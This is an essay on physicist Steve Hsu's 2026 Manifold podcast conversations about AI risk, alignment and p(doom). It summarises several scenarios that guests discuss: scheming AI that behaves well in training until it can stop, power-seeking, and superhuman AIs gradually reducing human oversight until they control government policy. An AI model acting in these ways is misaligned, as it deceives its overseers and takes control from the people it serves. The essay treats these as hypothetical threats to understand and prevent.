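# Steve Hsu on AI risk, alignment and doom: what he has said on the Manifold podcast

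## Steve Hsu, Manifold and his long dispute with MIRI

Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University and the host of Manifold, a podcast of long conversations with scientists, writers, technologists and investors. He studied at Caltech and Berkeley, taught at Yale and the University of Oregon, and served for a time as Michigan State's senior vice president for research. He also co-founded several technology companies, including Genomic Prediction, Othram and SuperFocus.ai, which builds products on large language models. In 2026 he devoted a good part of the podcast to whether AI far more capable than any human would be a catastrophe for humanity, and whether anyone could do anything about it beforehand. He discussed this with AI safety researchers and with people who think those researchers are badly wrong. He also gave his own opinions, some of them after the formal interview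 had ended.

Hsu has friends and interests in the industry he talks about. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, invested early in one of Hsu's startups, when Altman was still at the incubator Y Combinator. Hsu told Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that he "reflexively" defends Altman and has always found him a fairly straight talker. Ngo replied that Altman has an earnest mode and a Machiavellian mode, and Hsu conceded that this was the better description. Hsu (2026) opens *State of AI, Summer 2026* by reading out a recruiting notice for "some friends" at Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training and testing AI models and counts the top AI labs among its customers. The notice offers $500,000 a year to an engineer who will write tests for misaligned behaviour, and $300,000 to someone who can invent puzzles that language models cannot yet solve. It also appears on the page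 for a later episode, *Machine God*.

None of this shows that he changes his views to suit anyone. In the same summer episode he warned that OpenAI might go public at three times its fair value, which a promoter would be unlikely to tell investors. His enthusiasm for the technology comes partly from his own research. *Physics Letters B* published his paper on modifications to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. After the journal accepted it, he revealed that the main ideas had come from GPT.

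### The film

Many of the 2026 interviews also serve as footage for a documentary that Hsu is making with John Greer, a writer and former startup founder, and Lei Huang, an AI research scientist and ethnographer. They first called it *Dreamers and Doomers*, after the accelerationists who want to build AI as fast as possible and the people, many of them across the bay in Berkeley, who fear that it will kill everyone. The first guest in the series was a dreamer, Jeremy Nixon, co-founder of the San Francisco group house for AI developers AGI House, in Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers*. The second was Jesse Hoogland, who runs the AI safety organisation Timaeus, in Manifold's *AI DOOM* (2026), released on 26 February. Ngo followed on 9 April in Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026). The filmmakers also interviewed Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement and uses the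 pseudonym Beff Jezos, for Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

Hsu compares the project to Joan Didion's essay on San Francisco in the 1960s, as an attempt to capture a strange local scene before it changes everywhere else. He also wants people in power to understand recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better versions of themselves) and gradual disempowerment (people losing influence step by step as they hand decisions to AI). He thinks these people worry about AI, if at all, because data centres may harm the environment or because a son may not find a job. The film's fundraising appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, describes much the same aim and names "elites and people in power" as the audience. By August 2026 the filmmakers had finished shooting, largely at their own expense, and had submitted a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW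 festivals.

The appeal also describes a failed outcome, in which few people watch the film and it neither changes opinions nor brings more people into AI safety. This is a slightly odd way for Hsu to measure success, since he has believed for well over a decade that the central problem of AI safety has no solution. The wording is aimed at donors and may not fully reflect his own hopes, but he has supported safety research from early on, for reasons explained below.

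The makers have since renamed the film *Machine God*, partly because many of the people in Berkeley disliked the word "doomer". Hsu reports their complaint fairly. As he understands it, the label suggests that a worried person is a depressive with an odd personality, when the worry is supposed to come from dispassionate reasoning. His defence is that he hears them say "doom" all the time, so it is "fair game" to call them doomers. This doesn't really answer the complaint. An oncologist talks about cancer all day, but a nickname that hinted at morbidity would still be unfair to her. Hsu has a better case that the word is in accepted use, since at least one of his guests from the safety side, Hoogland, applied it to himself.

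### Existential risk, alignment and p(doom)

When Hsu asked where the argument about existential risk comes from, Hoogland distinguished two meanings of the term. In the first, humanity survives but never reaches its potential. AI systems make most of the decisions, and people live on as a second species, much as chimpanzees and orangutans do now. In the second, everybody dies. The usual account is that a very powerful AI has a goal humans don't share and, without malice, uses their resources and the matter they are made of for something else because they are in the way.

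Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what humans want. It is hard because developers set a modern system's goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers step by step until the system's output matches what they want. Many different internal programs would produce the same output, and two that behave identically in training can behave differently in an unfamiliar case. Hoogland told Hsu that most of the risk in the "rogue AI" stories comes from this possible difference in behaviour.

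Nixon complained to Hsu that "alignment" once meant keeping an AI in line with human interests while it rewrites itself in unpredictable ways, with no human feedback to correct it. People now use the word for routine work on training a chatbot to behave. Hsu's dispute with MIRI is about the older and much harder problem. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether alignment is "solvable" arises because speakers use the word in these two different senses.

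P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Hoogland, half joking, defined doom as an "ineffable bad feeling" about what might happen, ranging from extinction to a world in which only the Amish remain. He put his own P(doom) at 10 to 90%. Hsu, whose figure is about the same, had just told him that asking for a number was "kind of actually stupid". Nixon objects to the whole concept as a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument that people must act on a threatened loss because it is so large, however improbable it is.

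### "Not a solvable problem"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. They are two of the most prominent people warning that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would probably end humanity. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, and in *The AI Doc* (2026), its viewer's guide to a different documentary, it recalls that its people started out as accelerationists.

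Hoogland says the field grew out of Yudkowsky's realisation, in the early 2000s, that transformative AI might arrive before anyone was ready for it. The deep learning boom was still about a decade off, so nobody knew what such an AI would consist of. Early researchers therefore took idealised mathematical models of a superintelligence, asked what would make such an agent safe, and hoped to work back from there to systems that someone could build. One of these models is AIXI, an imaginary agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it. The method is attractive because a theorem about an ideal agent might hold for any sufficiently capable machine, however it was built.

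Hsu says he had this argument with Yudkowsky and Soares "going back 15 years", which would mean it began around 2011. He says he asked them what they thought they were going to do, and told them that nobody would prove any guarantees about such systems. The date is from his memory, but he had told much the same story in a 2023 episode with three engineers from SuperFocus. There he recalled telling the MIRI people when he first met them, perhaps more than ten years before, that alignment was "not a solvable problem".

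The 2023 version is more useful because Hsu gave his reasons. He argued that people cannot predict in general how such a system will behave, so they can hardly constrain it, and that the system is smarter than they are. When one of the engineers asked how easy he found it to align with his teenager, Hsu said "Very damn hard" and added that if he cannot make his teenagers do what he wants, he will not manage it with a superpowerful AI. He also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable about small birds who bring home an owl's egg, hoping the owl will protect them.

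His most distinctive reason comes from physics. In a chaotic system, two starting points a tiny distance $\delta$ apart separate roughly as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $t$ is time. Because this growth is exponential, measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the reliable forecast by only a fixed amount of time, no matter how precise the measurement already was. Hsu thinks a "hyper-intelligent, complicated creature" would be unpredictable in the same way.

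This seems right as an argument against forecasting a superintelligence move by move, but it is weaker as an argument against guarantees, because a guarantee need not be a forecast. A frictionless double pendulum is a standard example of chaos, and nobody can say where it will be in an hour, yet one can prove that it will never rise above the height its energy allows. MIRI needed a property that, like the pendulum's energy, stays the same while the system learns and changes, and that amounts to "acts as humans want". Nobody has found one, and Hsu may well be right that nobody will, though chaos alone doesn't establish that.

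In 2023 Hsu still saw a point in the effort. He told the engineers that, as an engineering problem, people should still try to nudge the system toward being a safer creature. He spent much of that conversation arguing the safety side's case to three young men who were mostly not worried. When one of them, Jordan, asked whether it made sense to halt progress on the off chance of disaster, Hsu compared him to someone who enjoys the intellectual challenge of working with plutonium. Hsu also mentioned that other people might propose a tax on AI profits, with 1% going to alignment research.

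Manifold otherwise has little about catastrophic risk from before 2026. In *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, a solo episode from the months after ChatGPT appeared, Hsu said the "major problem" with language models was that they make up facts. He was then launching a startup to stop them from doing so.

### What MIRI conceded, and Hoogland's reply

Hsu believed he had won the argument. He told Hoogland he thought the MIRI researchers had "at one point admitted they can't succeed", and asked whether he had misunderstood. Hoogland said this was not entirely correct, and that MIRI had concluded its kind of theoretical research probably would not succeed in the time that seemed to be left. He said most people there still believe in something like a textbook from the future, meaning that if humanity had the understanding it will have in a hundred years, the part needed to align a superintelligence would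 fit in a book. They think the main difficulty is that humanity may not get a second chance if it gets AI wrong.

So MIRI gave up on finding a solution in time but still believed that one exists. Hsu had always made the stronger claim that there is none. The two positions have nearly the same practical implications for this decade, since on either view a proof is unlikely to be ready when superintelligence arrives. They differ on whether more time would help.

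Hoogland gave a second answer after the formal interview. Hsu had said that in the long run, once there are systems that "the apes don't understand at all", there would be no guarantees. Hoogland replied with the idea of asymptotic guarantees, which he credits to the researcher Geoffrey Irving. These combine proofs about where a training process would end up if it ran for long enough with an estimate of how close it has actually come.

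His example was debate, a training game in which two AI agents argue for and against a proposition. Researchers first use game theory to try to prove that the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is an honest answer. Then they train real systems on the game. These systems will never reach the equilibrium exactly, so the last step is to estimate the size and character of the remaining gap using learning theory, a field close to Timaeus's own work.

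The kind of errors a trained system makes matters as much as how often it makes them. Suppose it gives a false answer to one question in a thousand. If the errors are random, asking again will catch most of them. But a system with the same error rate is dangerous if all its errors fall on questions where lying would benefit the system. Hoogland himself distinguished noise around the honest solution from a structured error in which the system has learned to pass for honest. If the method works, developers could use more computing power in training to become more confident that they have the honest solution.

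Hsu said, "I can certainly believe that," and added that he didn't find it implausible. He was right to take it seriously, because the proposal gets around two of his reasons from 2023. It requires predicting only where the training settles, not what the system will do along the way, and one can sometimes prove where a system will settle even when it is too complicated to forecast. In debate, the hope is that an opponent as clever as the superintelligence will expose a lie that the human would have missed, so the human doesn't have to outwit the superintelligence.

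Much of Hsu's objection still stands, and he could accept every step of the reply without giving up what he told MIRI. Hoogland was describing a research programme, and he made his claims conditional on the proof being found and the work succeeding. The theorem would cover an idealised game, and someone would have to show that its assumptions hold for real judges and real networks. Honesty in a debate is also a narrower property than good conduct by an agent acting in the world. And the guarantee would apply to one system trained in one way, whereas Hsu was talking about the long run, after AI systems have designed their successors several times over. A trustworthy first generation might help its makers check the second, and so on, but this is only a hope, and nothing Hoogland described would prove that the guarantee carries over from one generation to the next.

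## February 2026: alignment, the chance of doom and AI as humanity's descendants

A superintelligence might behave well even if nobody can prove that it will, so Hoogland still had to explain why he expects trouble. Hsu asked him to aim the explanation at "some very boring 60-year-old theoretical chemistry professor" who doubts that there is a problem. Hsu also gave the fullest account of his own outlook in this conversation, mostly after the two had said goodbye for the cameras.

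### Hoogland's case for risk

Hoogland began with the speed of AI progress. He relied on METR, a research group that measures how long a software task AI systems can complete half the time, where length is the time a person needs for the task. That length has been growing exponentially. Hoogland warned that such trends end, but he expected a few more doublings, and within four years systems that could do a full day's work and probably a full week's. (By the end of 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day.) He called this his safest argument because it needs few other assumptions. If the world changes that fast, nobody knows what comes next. Harm could come from people misusing AI, from the AI itself, or from a situation in which nobody does anything wrong but the result is still terrible.

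Hsu thought most people would accept this much, give or take a factor of two on the dates. But it only supports a fear of upheaval, which humanity has survived many times, so he asked where the existential risk came from.

Hoogland answered that developers set an AI system's goals only indirectly, and that those goals grow out of what he called "the amorphous blob that is the entire internet". He rejected the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an old claim in the field that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, because abilities and goals come out of the same training process and so can't be wholly independent. He worries that the science of how training produces either one is still elementary, and that nobody can rule out a bad combination.

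Since many different goals fit the same behaviour in training, the last step is to ask which one a system will end up with. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a mathematical reason why training might settle on the wrong one. Suppose a network could end up with either of two solutions: $u$, which is simple and misaligned, or $v$, which is complicated and does what its makers intended. Take a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network and updates on each example. After $n$ examples, its preference for the misaligned solution is roughly

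$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx (\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n-(\ell_u-\ell_v)\,n,$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's average error on the data and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The misaligned solution gains from being simpler, but that advantage grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while the penalty for its larger errors grows with $n$ itself. Enough data will therefore favour the right solution, though "enough" can be a lot. If the complexities differ by 10 and the average errors by 0.001, the learner prefers the misaligned solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples. And if both solutions fit the training data equally well, the penalty is zero and the simpler one stays ahead however much data arrives.

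Developers train real networks by a different method, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues only hypothesise that it has the same bias towards simplicity. The formula also doesn't show that bad goals are simpler than good ones. The researchers worry that human values are complicated, so a cruder substitute may often be available. Still, the argument makes good behaviour in tests rather weak evidence of how a network will behave in new situations.

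Hoogland told John Greer, who took over the questions at the end, that the field now focuses too much on "scheming", in which an AI realises it is in training and behaves as its trainers want until it can safely stop. He prefers the older and more general worry about underdetermined goals, which doesn't require the AI to be deceitful. He expects AIs to tend to seek power under many different goals, because power is useful for most things.

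### How hard alignment is

Hsu called this a "very defensible argument" for some risk, possibly an existential one. When Hoogland compared AI development to steering a nuclear chain reaction, Hsu recalled the Manhattan Project physicists who calculated whether their first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He agreed that nobody is close to being able to do a similar calculation for AI.

They disagreed about whether anyone ever will. Hoogland suspects that intelligence is quite simple underneath and that alignment will look simple too, in retrospect. Hsu said his intuition was the opposite, though he allowed that there might be a universal learning algorithm much simpler than people now expect. He said the variety of possible minds is vast, and that it "seems quite hard" to make them fit what an "ape circa 2030 wants out of life".

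These two claims are compatible, and Hsu was right to separate them. A short recipe for learning can produce very different minds from different data. But the size of the space of possible minds is a weak argument by itself, because developers don't draw minds from it at random. The important question is which part of the space their training reaches.

Hoogland replied, roughly, that training comes in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from the internet and in the process picks up some picture of what people want. In post-training, its developers draw out one of the many characters it has learned to imitate, preferably a helpful butler who also refuses harmful orders. He saw this as some reason to hope that developers are starting from roughly the right place.

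Hoogland then undercut his own point. Post-training increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the developers' software rewards what works, and this stage takes a growing share of the total effort. He fears that it will "burn away the human prior", the human starting point that makes today's models seem safe. The danger grows as developers push past human skill, where the internet has no examples to copy. This seems to be the strongest support for Hsu's side in the whole exchange, because rewarding a model mainly for what succeeds does much less to keep it similar to the people whose writing it first learned from.

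Hoogland's remaining hope is that the industry will develop a scientific understanding of AI because it needs one. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI with the steam engine, which also needed a science before people could prevent disasters. Hoogland told Hsu that tinkerers built the early engines without any theory, but further gains eventually required thermodynamics. If AI follows the same path, companies that care only about capability will have to pay for the knowledge needed for safety.

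Hsu pointed out that the argument works just as well for someone who doesn't care about safety. Hoogland replied that, at the margin, deeper understanding helps safety more than capability, though he granted that it might not be enough. The history of steam is also less reassuring than it sounds, because boilers kept exploding for decades after Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. An industry can survive repeated accidents, but humanity can't if, as MIRI believes, it gets only one try with AI.

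### The same number in a different mood

Hsu committed himself to little when he said that his own p(doom) was "probably about the same as yours", because two people can agree on a range of 10 to 90% even if one thinks catastrophe unlikely and the other expects it. The range does exclude a negligible risk, and Hsu had already said that even its lower end meant a "pretty significant risk of something really not good happening".

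Hsu adopted a number shortly after calling the request for one stupid, which is a little odd, but he had done much the same in 2023. In a Manifold conversation with the SuperFocus engineers that year, he called such estimates "kind of like stupid", then pressed one of the engineers to say whether the chance of something going wrong was at least 10%, or 1%. He probably objects to false precision. The situation is too complicated to put much weight on a particular figure, but a person can still say whether the chance is large enough to worry about.

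Hsu said he was cheerful because he was "hardwired to be pretty positive and optimistic", so his numbers might match Hoogland's even though "the vibe" did not. He was also cheerful because he grew up with terrible computers and used to be afraid that AI wouldn't get anywhere in his lifetime. He had told Jeremy Nixon that he envied people Nixon's age, and was happy that as "an old guy" he would at least see the takeoff.

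This makes his position psychologically coherent, since two people can agree on the odds of a disaster and feel very differently about it. But it gives nobody else a reason to feel as he does, and everybody else is exposed to the same risk. Temperament also can't be the whole explanation, because Hoogland described himself to Greer as "temperamentally optimistic. Rationally doomy."

Hoogland also said that people in AI safety are probably more neurotic than most, and that this is a good thing. He argued that people in conditions far from those in which humans evolved should be a little more conservative and rely more on "the neurotic people in the tribe". Hsu answered "that's a good point" three times.

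This is a good point, but something Hoogland himself said later limits it. He told Greer that builders need some naive optimism, because anyone who judged a new company's odds correctly would rarely start one. This works out well for ordinary ventures, since a founder who misjudges the odds mostly loses his own time and his investors' money. The case for listening to anxious people is strongest where a mistake would be unfamiliar and irreversible, as it would be with superintelligence by Hsu's own estimate.

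### The successor argument

Hsu had ended the formal interview by asking for Hoogland's reaction to what he called the "accelerationist transhumanist view", transhumanism being the hope that technology will carry people beyond the limits of the human body and mind. On this view, if ape brains are still running this part of the galaxy in a thousand years, something has gone terribly wrong. (The transcript has "aren't being run", which would contradict everything that follows.) Humans are a weak and imperfect species, on this view, and should desire rather than fear a future in which they create something greater, which will understand quantum gravity, build faster-than-light engines and stride across Jupiter in metal bodies a kilometre tall.

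Hsu presented this as other people's view and asked for an emotional response to it, so it would be a mistake to quote it, including the kilometre-tall bodies, as his own belief. He gave his own view after the goodbye, and it made weaker claims.

Hsu said he was "more into this like heroic future". His reason is that an AI system first learns from everything people have written down, and he doesn't think it will ever forget that part, though it may later learn so much more that the human part becomes a tiny fraction of what it knows. He imagined a superhuman colossus exploring the multiverse and finding a species of floating squid with a weird mating ritual. At any moment it could ask itself what an AI safety researcher in Berkeley in 2026 would have thought of them. In that sense, Hsu said, "we're gonna continue living through these things".

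Hsu thought the colossus would not take orders. He compared it to his son, who won't do exactly what his father wants and will "do his own heroic things". He thought the question was partly whether to see the machine as a "superpower descendant" or as Yudkowsky's alien, which smashes an anthill because it has grown tired of the ants.

The idea is older than the interview, though his reason for it has changed. Hsu's essay *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, published in Nautilus in about 2015, predicted a world of ordinary humans, genetically enhanced humans and vast machine intellects, in which the ordinary humans would lose touch with the most important events. He called machines that had evolved entirely in silico "alien" and hybrids of human and machine "strangely familiar". In 2023, according to Manifold's transcript, he told the engineers that minds living in silico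 could be "our descendants" because so much of what they know comes from people. He hoped these minds would put humans somewhere nice. His reason presumably changed because language models gave purely artificial minds human knowledge that he hadn't expected them to have.

Hoogland had several replies that make this picture much less comforting. When Hsu described the colossus consulting its memory of Berkeley, Hoogland began to say that there was a large gap between that and something else, but Hsu interrupted to agree that it wouldn't do what people want. The gap matters more than this quick agreement suggests, because it's possible to know what someone would think without caring about it, as a good confidence trickster does when he uses his understanding of his victim's hopes.

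Hoogland then compared training to childhood. He said that people sometimes become psychopaths, and he linked this to early trauma. He had no idea whether anything in a model's training could properly be called trauma, but he thought some of it probably leaves scars that are hard to remove later. This is weak evidence about neural networks, but it works well enough as a reply to Hsu, because descent from humans doesn't guarantee decency even in people, who share far more with their parents than a body of writing.

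Most fathers can also let go because a son who turns out badly can do only limited harm, which isn't true of a superintelligence. Hoogland gave Greer an example in which the AI is the parent. A well-aligned AI that wants the best for people and is much more capable than they are might quietly narrow their choices to the ones it knows are good for them. Humanity could lose control of its future this way even if the AI meant no harm.

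Hoogland is still open to succession. He told Hsu that, like many people in AI safety, he comes from the same transhumanist tradition, and that it would be a shame not to do something wonderful with the universe. But he thinks that if developers repeatedly leave the outcome to chance, they should expect many kinds of alien mind. He wants continuity, perhaps even "succession of some kind", provided that people have a say in where it goes.

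Someone who wants humans to continue will find even this too generous. Hsu put that objection fairly a few months later, in a Manifold interview with Guillaume Verdon. He described a person "wedded to this ape body" for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon replied that a species that stays static gradually becomes less fit and dies out, and that nobody can stop the exploration of other forms of life. He may be right, but his prediction doesn't address whether anything could make up for that loss.

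### What Hsu wants from safety research

Whether the machine will be a descendant or an alien depends on its goals, not on how people frame it. Hsu seems to accept this, since he told Hoogland straight afterwards that he was "all for safety research". He said people should try to understand these systems more deeply, even if only trial and error works in the end, and should do everything they can to raise the probability of "descendants that we like" rather than descendants that crush us. This departs from the view he had put as a question, that people shouldn't be afraid. It also fits his long-standing doubt about guarantees, because people can make a good outcome more likely without being able to prove it will happen.

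The effort he supports is small. Hoogland estimated that one to two thousand people work on AI safety full time and that the field spends about half a billion dollars a year, apparently including the labs' own spending. Hsu had put 2026 spending on data centres, training and running models at 2% of US GDP, or around $600 billion, over a thousand times as much.

He also reported that many researchers who work purely on capabilities are glad somebody is trying but don't expect the safety people to succeed. Hoogland answered that the safety people had already accomplished too much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came from their community and helped turn raw text predictors into useful chatbots. Many of them now regret it because it advanced capabilities. So Hsu's support for safety research doesn't conflict much with his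 enthusiasm for AI, and some of that research may bring his heroic future closer.

### Jeremy Nixon's objections

Hoogland and Hsu disagreed more about the mood than about the danger. Nixon, whose Manifold interview came out two weeks earlier, on 12 February 2026, rejects apocalyptic talk. He thinks people in Berkeley have adopted a "heroic ideology" and that it is fun to live as someone whose actions decide whether everything continues to exist. Hsu asked whether he meant that they were looking for an apocalypse because they wanted to be heroes, and Nixon said yes. Hsu played along, saying it would "suck" to want only a promotion and a nice girlfriend.

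This is a weak argument about AI, since people can enjoy fighting a threat that is real. Nixon partly conceded this when he said that if the threat is real, the heroic response is "the most admirable thing". He also admitted that his own circle has a creator's God complex, while Berkeley has a saviour's. Hsu suggested that selection might explain some of the contrast, with people prone to neuroticism ending up on one side of the bay and natural optimists on the other.

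Nixon next objected that AGI had already existed for about three and a half years and everybody was still alive. He counts any model that can take on more or less arbitrary tasks as AGI. Hsu called this definition "perfectly reasonable" but pointed out that people in Berkeley are afraid of a different kind of AI, one that improves itself recursively, gets out of control, vastly surpasses human intelligence and has aims of its own. Hsu's answer is right because, even if we accept Nixon's definition, humanity's survival alongside chatbots is very little evidence of how it would fare alongside the system Hsu described.

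He was more convincing about the field's old thought experiments, in which an AI asked for paperclips converts the universe into them, or destroys the world to make sure it has picked up a strawberry. Nixon traces these to an older kind of software that searched for extreme solutions and broke on small errors, and he says Yudkowsky never properly updated them for machine learning. But Hoogland's case starts from how developers train networks now, not from an AI misreading a request.

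Hsu had guessed that younger researchers, who know more about these networks, would be more measured than Yudkowsky. Nixon dismissed their position as a bias towards seeing danger. Hoogland, who belongs to that generation, was measured, but he still gave a range for the chance of doom that went up to 90%.

Nixon's low estimate comes partly from his research at Google Brain, where he studied whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. He found the systems' limits sobering. He expects AI that thinks like a person but much faster, and doubts that it will become qualitatively better any time soon. He said language models do well for a while and then reach a ceiling, though the models released since then have shown no sign of one.

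Nixon's views are also in some tension with his day job. His company, Infinity, builds agents that automate research, including research into better ways of training AI, and he would like it to produce most of the world's scientific progress within five years. Hsu said that with his "Eliezer hat" on, this was getting "dangerously close" to AI that improves itself. Nixon replied that people are far more likely to die for lack of the treatments such research could find. He prefers to talk about "P(life)", the chance that people now alive will survive. For someone his age, he puts it at only 10 to 15%. He expects the rest to die of ordinary diseases, largely because fear and regulation will hold progress back.

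This is a serious argument for haste, but its strength depends on the number he started with. When Greer put a similar argument to Hoogland, Hoogland answered that you have to compare the expected losses, and that people with different probabilities will reach completely different conclusions. Nixon more or less agrees. He said that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed his odds, they would be doing roughly what he does. He also said that treating AI as the only thing worth caring about would be rational given "some substantial probability of actual catastrophe", and Hsu's own estimate is substantial.

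## Spring 2026: whether AI catastrophe is a tail risk or the likely outcome

In spring 2026, Hsu tried out an argument for caution about AI that is meant to persuade even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. He made it to Richard Ngo in episode 109 of Manifold. Ngo studied computer science and philosophy, worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, and later became OpenAI's in-house futurist, a job he says existed only because Altman wanted it to.

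### The alien landing

Hsu asked Ngo to imagine an AI that can act on its own indefinitely, has goals people don't fully understand, and is much smarter than humans. He compared its arrival to a far superior alien species landing a spaceship in New York. The day after the landing, nobody would know what the aliens want or be able to predict what they will want later. He said people wouldn't like having the aliens there whether the chance that they "smush" humanity is 1% or 99%, and that with AI, people would have created the aliens themselves.

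He then used this to argue for delay. Even someone very optimistic about controlling a machine that thinks better than people do should admit some small chance of failing. That risk doesn't exist until somebody builds the machine, so building it adds "a qualitatively new catastrophic tail risk" (a very bad but unlikely outcome). Hsu said it "might be wise" to put that off if people could. He compared it to nuclear energy, which brought great benefits along with a small new chance of wiping out life on Earth.

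Hsu first offered this as a steelman of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, though he slipped into the first person as he went on. When Ngo was puzzled by the emphasis on small probabilities, Hsu said he wasn't asserting that the probability is small, only that an optimist has to grant at least that much. His own range for p(doom) starts at 10%, which is high for a tail risk. He also said he had chosen the framing for "normies", such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff or "a bunch of guys at Davos", who would dismiss the argument as fantasy if he extrapolated too far.

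Listeners have to accept very little to agree with the argument, which is why it might work at Davos. But almost any powerful technology brings some small chance of disaster, so Hsu has to explain why AI is special. He said people would be making something that thinks better than they do and might then improve itself. He drew the same line as the *Dune* novels, in which a revolt called the "Butlerian jihad" ends in a ban on thinking machines. He would still accept weaker machines and genetically engineered superhumans. The superhumans worried him less than AI because an embryo has to grow up first, which gives everyone longer to see what is coming. The distinction is sensible, although Hsu co-founded a company that screens embryos.

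Even if AI is special in this way, the argument shows only that delay has some benefit, not how large that benefit is or what would be lost by delaying.

### The same 1% in two futures

Ngo said he was "basically on board" but didn't accept the tail-risk framing, which he thinks assumes that the world goes on as normal unless something strange happens. He expects that AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can), and especially superintelligence, will almost certainly send the world "haywire" in several ways. He would rather ask about "p normal", the probability that the next few decades bring less change than the last century did. He thinks a small risk of extinction deserves most of the attention if the future will probably be normal, but may be quite low on the list of priorities if it will probably be crazy.

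An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose extinction scores 0, an ordinary future scores 100, and building superintelligence now carries a 1% risk of extinction. Waiting ten years halves the risk but subtracts 0.2 points, because people go without the benefits in the meantime. In a normal future, these are the only things to weigh. Building now averages 99 points and waiting averages 99.3, so it's better to wait.

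Now suppose the extinction risk is still 1%, but if humanity survives, it is equally likely to end up at 180, where things have gone wonderfully, or at 20, where people are alive but no longer matter. Building now is still worth 99. But ten years of delay would probably also change the odds between the good and the bad future, and shifting those odds by one percentage point is worth about 1.6 points, over three times as much as the whole reduction in extinction risk.

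| Future | Build now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.0 | 99.3 | +0.3 |
| Wild, and waiting makes the bad future one point likelier | 99.0 | 97.7 | −1.3 |
| Wild, and waiting makes the good future one point likelier | 99.0 | 100.9 | +1.9 |

So Ngo is right that in a wild future, a small risk of extinction does little to settle whether to delay AI. But this isn't a reason to go faster. If people used the ten years to learn how to steer AI, the case for waiting would be about six times as strong as in the normal future. If governments enforced the delay by giving a few people control of AI, and those people kept it, waiting would be a mistake. Hsu's conclusion that delay "might be wise" still holds, but whether it is wise now depends mostly on what happens during the delay.

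The future at 20 points is close to what Ngo fears. When Lei Huang asked him for his most plausible doom scenario, he started with a political conflict inside the United States or China. To resolve it, people deploy AIs throughout the government and give them more and more power. The AIs, which are superhuman at persuasion and hacking, gradually reduce human oversight until they control most important policies. There may be no single moment when humanity loses control. The AIs might then be kind but unwilling to trust people, or they might be sadistic. Ngo thinks daily life could also change surprisingly little for many people while they lose whatever power they had. He said "maybe we all just become Africa", whose position today is hardly changed by data centres in America even as they concentrate power elsewhere.

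Ngo calls p(doom) ill-defined, partly because it's hard to say whether the kinder version of this counts as doom. Some definitions include even a future in which everyone is perfectly happy staying in the solar system, because humanity would have lost most of the resources it could have had. People also disagree about whether uploading (copying a mind into a computer) counts as dying. Ngo compared estimating p(doom) to asking someone in 1500 when the industrial revolution would come. He thinks that if people understood doom well enough to give it a probability, they would be about halfway to preventing it.

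He was worried that listeners would find this comforting. Some people reason that everything will be fine because nobody knows p(doom), but Ngo said such reassurances don't work. Hsu's alien argument was a reasonable attempt to do without a number, since the aliens are a cause for worry whether p(doom) is 1% or 99%. But people deciding whether to delay still have to compare that worry with others, so they need at least a rough idea of its size.

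### What to tell the generals

Ngo argued that people who hear a diluted warning choose the wrong remedy. This answers a reply Hsu could make, that all this is too much for a general, who only needs to hear that the risk isn't zero. Ngo said AI safety advocates, especially effective altruists, had often talked about bioweapons because that danger is easy to explain. But someone worried about terrorists making bioweapons should want to consolidate power, which might be the wrong response to the risk of an AI takeover because the AI could then seize all the power in one place.

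Ngo thought Hsu's version was less misleading than that but had a similar fault. He argued that people who hear about a small risk add a couple more layers of safeguards, while people who hear that there is an 80% chance of a very weird future might at least begin to think about something more fundamental. He advised saying what you believe and letting the few people who will take it seriously do so. He called being laughed out of the room "a surprisingly powerful strategy" and mentioned that people had laughed at Altman for talking about AGI before events vindicated him.

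Altman is a favourable example, since most people whose ideas are laughed at never get another hearing. But Ngo isn't alone in this view. Manifold episode 112, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, released on 21 May 2026, features Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn told Hsu about a long debate among AI safety people over whether to campaign on nearby problems that the public understands better. He thinks they should admit those problems are real but say what they are actually worried about, because solving the nearby problems won't be enough.

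Hsu mostly follows this advice. He told Tallinn that the film would be almost entirely about existential risk and barely touch on the economy. So he is willing to understate the probability for a cautious audience, but he still focuses on existential risk.

### The jump to near certainty

Hsu described Yudkowsky and Soares's position as a worry about tail risk, but Ngo corrected him and said they would call extinction the very likely outcome. Hsu replied that this was the one place where he objects to them. He accepts the question "why are you rushing to create the tail risk?", but they sometimes seem to ask why people are rushing to create a certainty, which he doesn't understand. His charitable explanation was that they are being sloppy or quick in conversation, though at other times he thinks they really do put the probability at one.

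Earlier in the interview, Hsu had said that physicists are exacting with each other. A colleague may "excoriate" him if he is directionally right but slightly wrong about how far to trust his own confidence. His objection to Yudkowsky and Soares comes from the same habit. He told Ngo that he would ask them to refine their claim when he interviewed them. Manifund's page for the film lists both men among the people the filmmakers had interviewed by August, so the footage may include their answer.

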